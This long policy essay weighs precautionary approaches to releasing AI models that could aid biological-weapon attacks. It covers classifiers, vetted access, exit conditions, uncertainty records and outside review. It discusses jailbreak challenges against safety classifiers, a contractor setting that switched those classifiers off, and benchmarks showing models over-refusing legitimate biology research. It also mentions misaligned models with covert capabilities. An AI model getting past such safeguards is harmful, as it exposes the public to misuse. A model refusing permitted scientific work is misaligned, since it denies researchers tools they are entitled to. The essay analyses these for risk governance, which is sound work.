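The precautionary principle comes in many versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautions, cost-effective or not, whenever an activity threatens health or the environment. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* presents problems for versions that require caution even when cost-benefit analysis advises against it.

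Critics argue that the precautionary principle is either too weak to guide decisions or too strong to follow. The weak version is only that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, which hardly anybody disputes and which doesn't tell a regulator what to do. The strong version forbids anything that might cause a disaster, which can include the precaution itself. It would forbid a decision owner both to release a model, because that might help someone start a pandemic, and to withhold it, because that might deprive scientists of a tool they need to stop one.

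The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to escape the dilemma by requiring precautions to be proportionate. According to a review of his book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, each version of the principle needs three parts: how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence there must be that the activity would cause it, and what precaution should follow. Proportionality then adds two requirements:

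- Consistency: a version must not recommend a precaution that the same version would also forbid.
- Efficiency: a version must favour cheaper precautions over more expensive ones.

The rule "do nothing that could conceivably contribute to mass deaths" fails the consistency test because it forbids both release and withholding. A regulator could instead require a plausible threat model and substantial uplift on relevant safe tasks before the rule applies. If an AI model meets that standard, the rule forbids open release. It forbids withholding only if someone has comparable evidence that scientists need this particular model to prevent mass deaths. In that case, withholding also fails the consistency test, but vetted access for those scientists may pass. The efficiency requirement would also favour vetted access over withholding if both gave enough protection.

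This is a good reply to the claim that precaution is always self-defeating, but it doesn't settle how much protection is enough. The regulator can also make the rule pass by choosing a convenient standard of evidence. The reviewer complains that Steel relies on vague terms such as "catastrophe". Steel counts climate change as a possible catastrophe because millions could suffer, but doesn't count the loss of 1% to 3.5% of world output from a carbon tax, and the reviewer asks how to compare the two. A regulator weighing delayed medicines against a possible attack faces the same difficulty and will need something like the cost table.

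The reviewer also worries that Steel counts the same harm two or three times, since cautious scientists would report to cautious regulators, who would then apply a cautious rule. An AI developer could make the same mistake by using pessimistic test scores, adding a safety margin and then applying maximin.

### Comparing the precautions

The middle row of the cost table stands for several measures that a developer can combine.

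| Precaution | Can the developer change it later? | Cost to legitimate users | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Yes, often within days | Wrongly refused requests | Many hours of attacks by testers |
| Monitoring | Yes | Less privacy | Can reveal misuse, perhaps too late |
| Vetted access | Yes, by narrowing or revoking it | Paperwork, waiting, and exclusion for some | Mostly plausible reasoning |
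| Staged release | Yes, between stages | Later groups wait | Can produce evidence about common harms |
| Keeping weights private | Yes, by publishing them later | Outsiders can't fully examine or adapt the model | Keeps the other measures in place unless someone steals the weights |
| Delay | Yes, by releasing the model | Everyone waits | Prevents public misuse of this model, but not of rival models |

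The most direct evidence is for classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. On seven of the eight questions, successful answers contained less detail than an unguarded model's, though Anthropic thinks this is largely because people moved on as soon as they had passed.

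These results could understate the protection, because participants learned whether their answers were correct and an attacker would not. They could also overstate it, because Anthropic tested an earlier system, and the classifiers it deployed were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests. An attacker might also copy a jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards) that someone else had published.

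Anthropic considers a public jailbreak that works on most dangerous questions the most important threat. It pays up to $26,000 for reports of them, hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and uses slower, more powerful classifiers to look for them in past conversations. It can often fix one within 1 to 10 days, although deeper flaws could take months. Fast repairs should help if, as Anthropic assumes, attackers without expertise need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker against someone who gets a useful plan in one short session. Nobody has measured how much help an attacker needs, so the case for even this well-tested safeguard rests partly on an assumption that the missing study would test.

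Vetted access lets a developer keep strict filters for the public without imposing them on every scientist. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) promises stronger models to trusted institutions, whose use OpenAI would monitor and whose access it could narrow or revoke. The plan doesn't say how many applicants are waiting or have been rejected. Public health agencies and universities will probably qualify more easily than independent researchers or small laboratories in poor countries. A vetted user could also misuse the model or lose control of their account. Anthropic, which vets such users by hand, considers this unlikely.

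A staged release gives the model to some people before others. Manski shows that a planner can reduce the largest regret by dividing a population between two treatments. With the invented figures, withholding the model from a third of users and giving the rest safeguarded access would reduce the largest regret from 40 to about 27. But this assumes that harm falls in proportion to the number of users. Harm won't fall that way if the attackers are among those with access, so who the early users are matters more than how many there are.

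Delay is cautious only when it applies to the dangerous activity. Sunstein cites American government guidance that regulators lacking data might defer a decision, but that deferral has drawbacks. The public remains exposed while regulators wait to write a rule. Delaying a release protects people from the model, but the delay must achieve enough to justify what is lost by waiting. Suppose a year's delay loses six units of value. Waiting six months for the permitted trial described earlier would lose three units for information worth about one, and the trial could run while vetted users had access. Six months would be worthwhile if engineers used the time to halve the 90 units of harm that get past the safeguards, because at a 20% probability this would save nine units.

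### Why published weights are different

Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when a harm may be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A company keeps this kind of option by keeping a model's weights private, because it can then add a filter, suspend an account or withdraw the model after a worrying finding. Once it has published the weights, it can't change or recall other people's copies.

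Suppose the 1,000 units of harm from openly releasing a dangerous model and the 60 units lost by withholding it would both build up evenly over ten years. If researchers discover the danger after one year, a company that kept the weights private can withdraw the model. The total loss is then 154 units, with 100 from the year of harm and 54 from withholding the model for the other nine years. If the weights were published, the loss stays at 1,000. Being able to withdraw a dangerous model therefore saves 846 units, which averages to about 8.5 units if the probability of danger is 1% and 169 if it is 20%. Published weights benefit researchers and small companies, but those benefits would have to exceed that average to justify publication.

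The option to withdraw a model later is worth much less if the harm comes early, for instance from an attack in the first month. Withdrawal also doesn't erase answers that people have saved or stop a thief who has the weights from using them. Most importantly, the option is valuable only if the company might learn of a reason to use it. That evidence would have to come from a new trial on safe tasks, a jailbreak or a foiled plot, because the bridge study will never provide it. A company that keeps its weights private but stops looking for such evidence therefore gets little protection from being able to change its mind.

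### What safeguards cost scientists

Much of the burden of safeguards falls on biologists because their ordinary questions can resemble dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. A check that takes little computing monitors every exchange, and a larger classifier serves as a second stage. The extra computing is 3.5% of what the previous system needed. Testers found no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model.

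This rate is low, but it averages over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the refusals fell on them, the system would refuse 5% of biology requests. Tests that use only biology questions give much less favourable results. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave 19 leading models the same biology research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for models accessed through Anthropic's service as for the others. The 95% interval, which accounts for similarity among answers from the same model, is wide (5.7 to 77.6).

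Refusing more often didn't reliably make a model safer. Weidener and Brkić use a measure called Youden's J, which is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of legitimate requests it refuses. A model that separates the two perfectly scores 1, and one that can't tell them apart scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting requests with both peaceful and harmful uses. Half of the models they checked for this sometimes gave a warning and then helped anyway, which wouldn't show up in a count of refusals.

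*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software. The models refused a significant share of routine tasks and failed to recognise many disguised threats, because they reacted to alarming words more than to the underlying biology. The paper recommends different standards for a public chatbot and a platform restricted to verified scientists. *BioTIER* (2026) contrasts refusing whole areas of biology with a permissive approach that lets dangerous details through, and tests for more targeted refusals.

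Narrow screening may hinder scientists much less. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system for checking genetic engineering plans that refused none of 288 legitimate ones, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its wrongful refusal rate is 1.03%. But its designers generated the plans by varying a few fixed templates, so the limit may not hold for plans real scientists write. They also found two kinds of wording outside the test set that caused wrongful refusals, and fixed both problems. The test does not measure how many dangerous plans the system would catch.

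Some drawbacks of restriction don't appear in refusal rates. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A scientist still receives an answer, but from a less capable model. Measuring this drawback would require comparing how much work scientists get done with each model.

How much restrictions hinder legitimate users is harder to judge in cybersecurity. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra lists its new controls but gives no rate of wrongly refused requests. Astra later refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, but calculating Youden's J also requires the rate at which it refuses legitimate ones. That rate matters a great deal here because someone defending a hospital's network needs to find the same flaws as an intruder.

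The 10 units in the cost table could therefore be too low for a model that many biologists or security staff depend on. If the figures for safeguards were 40 units with a harmless model and 130 with a dangerous one, safeguards would have the lowest expected cost only when the probability that the model is dangerous is between about 4% and 22%. Reducing wrongful refusals helps safety as well as science, because it widens the range in which a developer would choose safeguards over open release.

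### Deciding in advance when to change course

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a hypothetical developer could set an exit condition for its safeguards. Testers measure how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. The developer enters the result into a model of how much misuse that effort would prevent, and sets a limit on the remaining risk. After release, the developer keeps measuring, for example by paying for reports of jailbreaks. If the estimated risk exceeds the limit, it improves the safeguards or changes the deployment.

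The difficulty is that the risk estimate also needs a figure for how much an unguarded model would help an attacker, which is what the bridge study would have measured. Conditions based on things people can observe are easier to enforce. For the model in the opening example, they might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| If this happens | The decision owner will |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on most dangerous questions survives for more than ten days | Limit biology requests to vetted users until engineers fix it |
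| A large trial on safe tasks finds at least threefold uplift for novices | Reconsider withholding the model within a month |
| Trials on several different safe tasks find little uplift, and filters refuse over 5% of legitimate biology requests | Narrow the filters |
| Six months pass without any of these | Renew, change or end the precaution, and give reasons |

The last condition is a date, because a precaution that can end only after a study that cannot ethically be run would be permanent. OpenAI's pause on some internal Astra work in August avoided this problem, since the work could resume once it met the new security requirements, even if the company had not settled how dangerous the model was.

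A year without an attack would be weak evidence that the model is harmless. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1% if the model is harmless and 5% if it is dangerous. One year without an attack would lower a 20% probability of danger only to about 19.3%. The decision owner would have to wait about 75 attack-free years for it to fall to 1.1%, the point at which open release becomes the option with the lowest expected loss.

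Evidence of benefit can be a good reason to relax restrictions, though. OpenAI's biodefence plan calls for measuring both how much expert use of AI improves defence and how much a model could increase misuse. If a trial showed that vetted laboratories developed treatments much faster with the full model, restricting it would be harder to justify, and the decision owner could widen access without new evidence about attackers.

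When a precaution has no exit condition, whether it stays in place tends to depend on who feels its drawbacks. An official who lifts a restriction may be blamed for a later attack but is unlikely to get credit for the research this allows, so keeping the restriction is safer for her. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 had no deadline and became standing policy.

A company that is losing customers, by contrast, is under pressure to relax its safeguards. Managers see complaints about refused requests every week, but they can't see an attack that the safeguards prevented. Like the politicians Sunstein describes, they bear the burden of a precaution now, while the benefit comes much later. They may drop the precaution when a competitor releases a less restricted model, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger. A published exit condition can't stop them, but it would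 let outsiders see that the company had relaxed its safeguards without the evidence it had said it would need.

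## How to record the remaining uncertainty

Outsiders can hold a company to an exit condition only if they know what it believed when it set the condition. The decision owner should therefore write down the residual risk, which is the chance and size of the harm left after safeguards, and the residual uncertainty, which is what she still doesn't know about that risk.

Suppose reviewers estimate the yearly chance of an attack at about 1 in 10,000 for each of two models. They think the true figure is between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 8,000 for the first model, but could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 for the second. A trial could narrow the range for the second model without making that model any safer. If developers improved the filter on either model, its risk would fall, but reviewers would be no better informed about the size of that risk.

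According to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use had switched off both Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers and the logging of suspicious conversations for contractors who gave feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people. During that time, the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

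The residual risk in February was therefore higher than Anthropic thought. Turning on the classifiers reduced that risk, while searching the old conversations reduced only the uncertainty about what had already happened. In that search, a Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. In August the company changed its February rating to "low".

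### Where the uncertainty comes from

A decision owner may be unsure about a model for several reasons, and each calls for different work. In the table, "elicitation" means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing link | Nobody has measured how success at a safe laboratory task carries over to a weapon | Only a bridge study would measure it; other evidence can support an assumption |
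| Sampling error | Four of 77 novices finished the Active Site tasks with models, and five of 76 without | More volunteers |
| Weak elicitation | A model fails a hacking test that it would pass with better software | Better tools and more attempts |
| Disagreement among experts | Five specialists give five different upper limits | Sharing their reasons, or a record of who was right on tasks that someone can check |

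An official who reads only that "substantial uncertainty remains" can't tell which of these remedies to pay for.

Companies also sometimes use one word for both the risk and the uncertainty. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models (roughly, models that act in ways their developers would object to) from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. This was cautious, but someone who sees only the new rating can't tell whether the danger has grown or the company has become less sure of its evidence. thezvi adds that "very low", "low" and "medium" don't seem to have strict definitions.

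### "No evidence of uplift" and "evidence of no uplift"

A small study can easily find no evidence of uplift even when a model helps a great deal. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. But with only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a useful gain, and the models it tested dated from summer 2023.

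To claim evidence of no uplift, a developer has to decide before the trial how much uplift would matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that level. If a doubling would matter, an interval of 0.9 to 1.4 is good evidence that the model gives no material uplift on the task. The interval from the Active Site trial, 0.24 to 2.62, is not. The two results therefore need different sentences:

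- "The trial found no clear uplift on these safe tasks, but it could have missed a doubling."
- "The trial makes a doubling on these safe tasks unlikely."

After either sentence, the record should add that no study has measured uplift on the dangerous task.

Summarising data can also turn a missing answer into a reassuring one. For its February report, Anthropic surveyed its staff as part of an argument that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found that the summary counted one missing response as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

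Sometimes a developer can only withdraw an earlier assurance. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes a report in which Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company writes that "we cannot make that same assurance" about its current models. Anthropic is being honest and doesn't claim that the new models are dangerous, but this wording, like "cannot rule out", gives no estimate.

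### What the existing formats require

AI developers already have several formats for writing about risk. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice sends a Model Report to the AI Office. STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI researchers have taken this method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

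| Format | What the writer has to state | What the writer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | Threat models, evidence, safeguards, the risk left after safeguards, and why the benefits justify it | A separate account of what is unknown; a result that would reverse the decision |
| Model Report | Why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin; foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail; how the developer decided | Dissent within the company |
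| STREAM | What each test measured, how evaluators elicited the model's best work, how people performed, and how the results led to the conclusion | Why the developer released the model |
| Safety case | A claim, the argument for it, and the evidence for each step | Doubts, unless the method calls for them |

The Model Report comes closest to requiring an exit condition, because the developer has to say what would undermine its own reasoning. The public may never see this, since developers only have to publish a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

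Anthropic's Risk Reports are public. Their list of required contents has no separate heading for uncertainty, but a report can still discuss it. The February report rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which clearly separates the level of risk from the uncertainty about it. Directly below the table of ratings, however, the report described the risks from every priority threat as low, without the qualification, and went on to conclude that the company's work passed a cost-benefit test.

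The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four limitations of its argument about misaligned models. One is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Anthropic could easily require such a list for every threat, including biological weapons.

STREAM deals with the tests that all these documents rely on. According to Gupta and colleagues, its designers found no model report that met all their criteria. A report can fall short even if the test was good, because the company may have described it poorly. But an outsider who doesn't know how hard evaluators tried to elicit a model's abilities can't judge what a low score means.

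Safety cases are probably the best of the four at exposing a gap in the argument, because the writers have to say which step each study supports. Some safety engineers also record doubts in the case, which they call "defeaters". Suppose a developer argues that novices who fail a safe laboratory task would also fail to make a weapon. A reviewer could add the doubt that an attacker might avoid the step that the task represents. The developer then has to answer the doubt or leave it recorded as open beside the claim it weakens.

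### Two rules from medicine and intelligence

Panels that write medical guidelines often use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty in a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and the panel lowers the rating for problems such as bias, small samples or indirect evidence. Evidence is indirect if the people, treatment or outcome in a study differ from those the panel cares about. The panel lowers the rating by one level for serious indirectness and by two for very serious indirectness, and it has to explain each reduction.

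Under GRADE, the Active Site trial would start with a rating of high as evidence about attackers. A panel would probably lower it two levels because the volunteers were not attackers and the tasks were harmless, and a third because so few people finished, leaving it at very low. Repeating the trial with 5,000 volunteers would restore only the level lost because so few people finished. GRADE therefore gives the decision owner a standard way to show that a large, well-run trial can still be weak evidence about a weapon.

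If these ratings are borrowed, a hurried reader may take "very low certainty" to mean "very low risk". The American intelligence agencies' directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, has a rule that helps with this. Analysts must distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgement, and may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst might write, "It is very unlikely that a novice could complete the second stage with this model. We have low confidence in this judgement because no study has measured that stage."

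The directive also gives the words numerical meanings. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and the lowest category, "almost no chance", means 1% to 5%. This scale works for many political forecasts, but it doesn't go low enough for catastrophes. A decision owner may need to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from a chance of 1 in a million, and both are below the lowest category, so she should write the number.

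### A sample entry

The entry below uses an invented model, Tern 3, and invented figures. Before testing, the company set two thresholds for the share of novices who might succeed in making a known biological weapon with the model's help if it had no safeguards. The company would release the model openly if the worst-case bound on that share was below 0.01%, withhold it if the bound was above 0.5%, and use safeguards if the bound fell in between.

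| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target claim | Even without safeguards on Tern 3, no more than 0.5% of novices who used it to try to make a known biological weapon would succeed. |
| Barred study and reason | A trial in which novices attempt the second of two stages. A participant who succeeded would have made a weapon, and no change in the law or the setting would remove that danger. |
| Substitute evidence | A trial of the first stage with harmless materials. With Tern 3, 14 of 150 novices succeeded (9.3%, 95% confidence interval 5.6% to 15%). With only the internet, 9 of 150 did (6%). |
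| Assumption that fills the gap | No more than 1% of novices who completed the first stage would complete the second, even with Tern 3. Five specialists gave upper limits of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and we used the middle one. |
| Likely direction of error | The first-stage figure is probably too high, because we gave volunteers a working laboratory. The second-stage figure may be too low, because two specialists gave higher ones. An error at the second stage could be much larger. |
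| Bound without the assumption | 15% |
| Bound with the assumption | 0.15% |
| Action | Release with biology filters, and give vetted researchers fuller access. |
| Decision owner | Ruth Harding, chief executive |
| Dissent | Daniel Frost, head of biosecurity, would withhold the model. He uses the specialists' highest figure, 5%, which gives a bound of 0.75%. |
| Exit condition | If a new trial raises the upper limit for the first stage to 50%, reconsider withholding within 30 days. If new trials lower it below 1%, consider open release. |
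| Review date | 1 June 2027, whatever has happened by then |

A reviewer can check the arithmetic. The trial's results are consistent with a success rate of up to 15% at the first stage, and 1% of 15% is 0.15%. The reviewer can also see how much depends on the assumption, because without it the bound is 30 times the level at which the company had said it would withhold the model.

She can then work out how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the decision. The bound reaches 0.5% if about 3.3% of novices could complete the second stage, which is a little over three times the company's assumption. At that point, the company's own rule would require it to withhold the model. One of the five specialists thought the share might be higher than 3.3%, so Frost's disagreement is about a specific number, and further discussion might resolve it.

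The exit condition uses the same arithmetic. An upper limit of 50% for the first stage would bring the bound to 0.5% even with the assumption, and a limit of 1% would bring it to 0.01%. Neither condition requires the study that cannot ethically be run.

The entry still omits how many people would try, which also affects the residual risk, and it relies on five people's opinions about something none of them has observed. Because the bound describes the model without safeguards, the company needs a second entry for the filters, with separate evidence and uncertainties.

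The same company could have written this instead: "Extensive testing found no evidence that Tern 3 gives meaningful uplift. Some uncertainty remains, but robust safeguards keep the risk low. We will continue to monitor the situation."

The company could defend all of this. The trial did not find a statistically significant difference, and the company does have safeguards. But a reviewer could not check:

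- How much uplift would count as "meaningful", or whether the trial could have detected it. The data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a rise of about 3.5 times.
- Whether anybody had studied the second stage. "Some uncertainty" sounds like the kind that more testing would remove.
- How low the risk is, and whether it would still be low if the filters failed.
- Who made the decision, and whether anyone objected.
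- What the company would have to observe before it changed course, or by when it would look again.

The vague version is also safer for its author. If someone later misuses the model, nobody can point to a figure that was wrong.

### What to leave out of the public version

The sample entry contains many numbers but nothing that would help an attacker. For example, it doesn't say what "the second stage" is. In a real entry, the evidence for the 1% figure would have to identify the obstacle that stops novices, which would show an attacker where to look for help. Other details worth withholding are the dangerous questions a model answered well, the wording of successful jailbreaks, and descriptions of where attackers' plans usually fail.

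The limits, bounds, dissent and dates rarely need to be secret. If a company removes them on safety grounds, it should have to explain how someone could use them to cause harm. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic removed some passages that could directly increase the risk of misuse and others that were commercially sensitive. A company should label each redaction with its reason, because the public has much less cause to accept commercial redactions.

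Under its current policy, Anthropic may also redact text to comply with the law or to protect people's privacy. It promises to disclose every redaction and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justifications will often be very general. A useful notice for Tern 3 might read: "We have removed two paragraphs that identify the second stage. The outside reviewer read them and agrees that they support an upper limit of 1%." The public would then know what kind of information was missing, which conclusion depended on it and who had checked it.

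Sometimes a company can delay publishing information instead of redacting it. Constantin reports that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of Anthropic's contractors and used the models without the biological classifiers. Publishing this while the gap was open would have shown attackers a way around the classifiers. After Anthropic closed the gap, publishing it mainly helped outsiders judge the company.

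If too few people read the full text, nobody can contradict the company, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the public version is misleading. That is a sensible number for most of a report, but it seems high for the few paragraphs that could most help someone make a weapon. A company could put those paragraphs in a separate annex for the decision owner, a handful of biosecurity staff, the outside reviewer and the regulator. Other employees could still read the rest and compare it with the public version.

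### What outside reviewers can add

An outside reviewer can read the redacted passages and say whether they support the conclusion. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it saw five passages withheld from the public, along with a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR lists this material and tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence.

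In its review of the February Risk Report, METR agreed that the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It also recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers. Anthropic responded with planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original, so people can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

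METR could agree with the conclusion partly because it had additional evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. A reviewer of the biology sections couldn't rely on the absence of attacks in the same way, so she would have to judge the original argument almost entirely on its merits.

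Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. If a model did very well on every biology test but had not crossed that threshold, Anthropic could black out most of the explanation without having to get a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. It did not request one for the August report, according to thezvi, who thinks it should next time.

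The policy's rules on who may review are stricter. Reviewers must have experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not get all their income from the company and its competitors. The trust has to approve them. They may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. For a biology report, Anthropic would also need people who understand laboratory work, and some of the best qualified may already advise AI companies.

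Timing is a bigger weakness. Outside reviewers receive a report within a week of it reaching the board and the trust, after the company's executives have approved it and any plans that follow from it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, by which time the model may have been public for months. They can expose a poor decision and improve the next one, but they usually can't prevent the poor decision itself. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report. A review after release is of little use when the developer plans to publish the model's weights.

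### Can a record excuse a decision already taken?

A company may decide to release a model and only then write down reasons for it. This has happened with safety cases in other fields. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in 2009 an independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified.

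An AI company faces similar temptations. If it has announced a launch date, or if its previous model caused no visible harm, its staff may look for an argument to justify the release. A detailed form gives them more places to make that argument.

The company can make this harder by fixing parts of the entry before it sees any results. For Tern 3, it set its two limits in advance, but the entry doesn't record when it decided to use the specialists' middle figure. If it decided after reading their answers, it could have picked that figure because the highest one would have forced it to withhold the model. Giving the outside reviewer a dated copy of the rules before the specialists answered would have removed this suspicion. The people who disagree should also write the dissent themselves, since the decision owner has a reason to make it sound weaker.

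A company can also change its risk thresholds between records. Anthropic's August report redefines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in terms of whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and thezvi worries that this leaves out other ways a model could help. Whether or not the change was justified, it makes the February and August verdicts harder to compare. Each entry should therefore quote the threshold in force on the day of the decision.

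Even a record written to justify a decision can be useful later if it is specific enough to be shown wrong. Anthropic published a rating in February, so outsiders could see in August that the company had revised it and why. They could not have seen this if the company had said only that it took biological risks seriously. Anthropic's policy also requires each Risk Report to discuss notable cases in which the company's safeguards differed from those it had described before.

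Being candid can hurt a company, however. Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors led to a headline about 133 million conversations without filters, while a company that never looked for such a gap would have had no bad news to publish. Some critics do give credit for openness. After the August report, thezvi had a slightly better opinion of Anthropic, partly because the report revealed mistakes that the company could have kept quiet. But a company can't count on customers or courts to be so generous, and its lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible. Regulators could reduce this pressure by requiring the same entry from every developer, so that a company that admitted a doubt would not look worse than a competitor that left it out.
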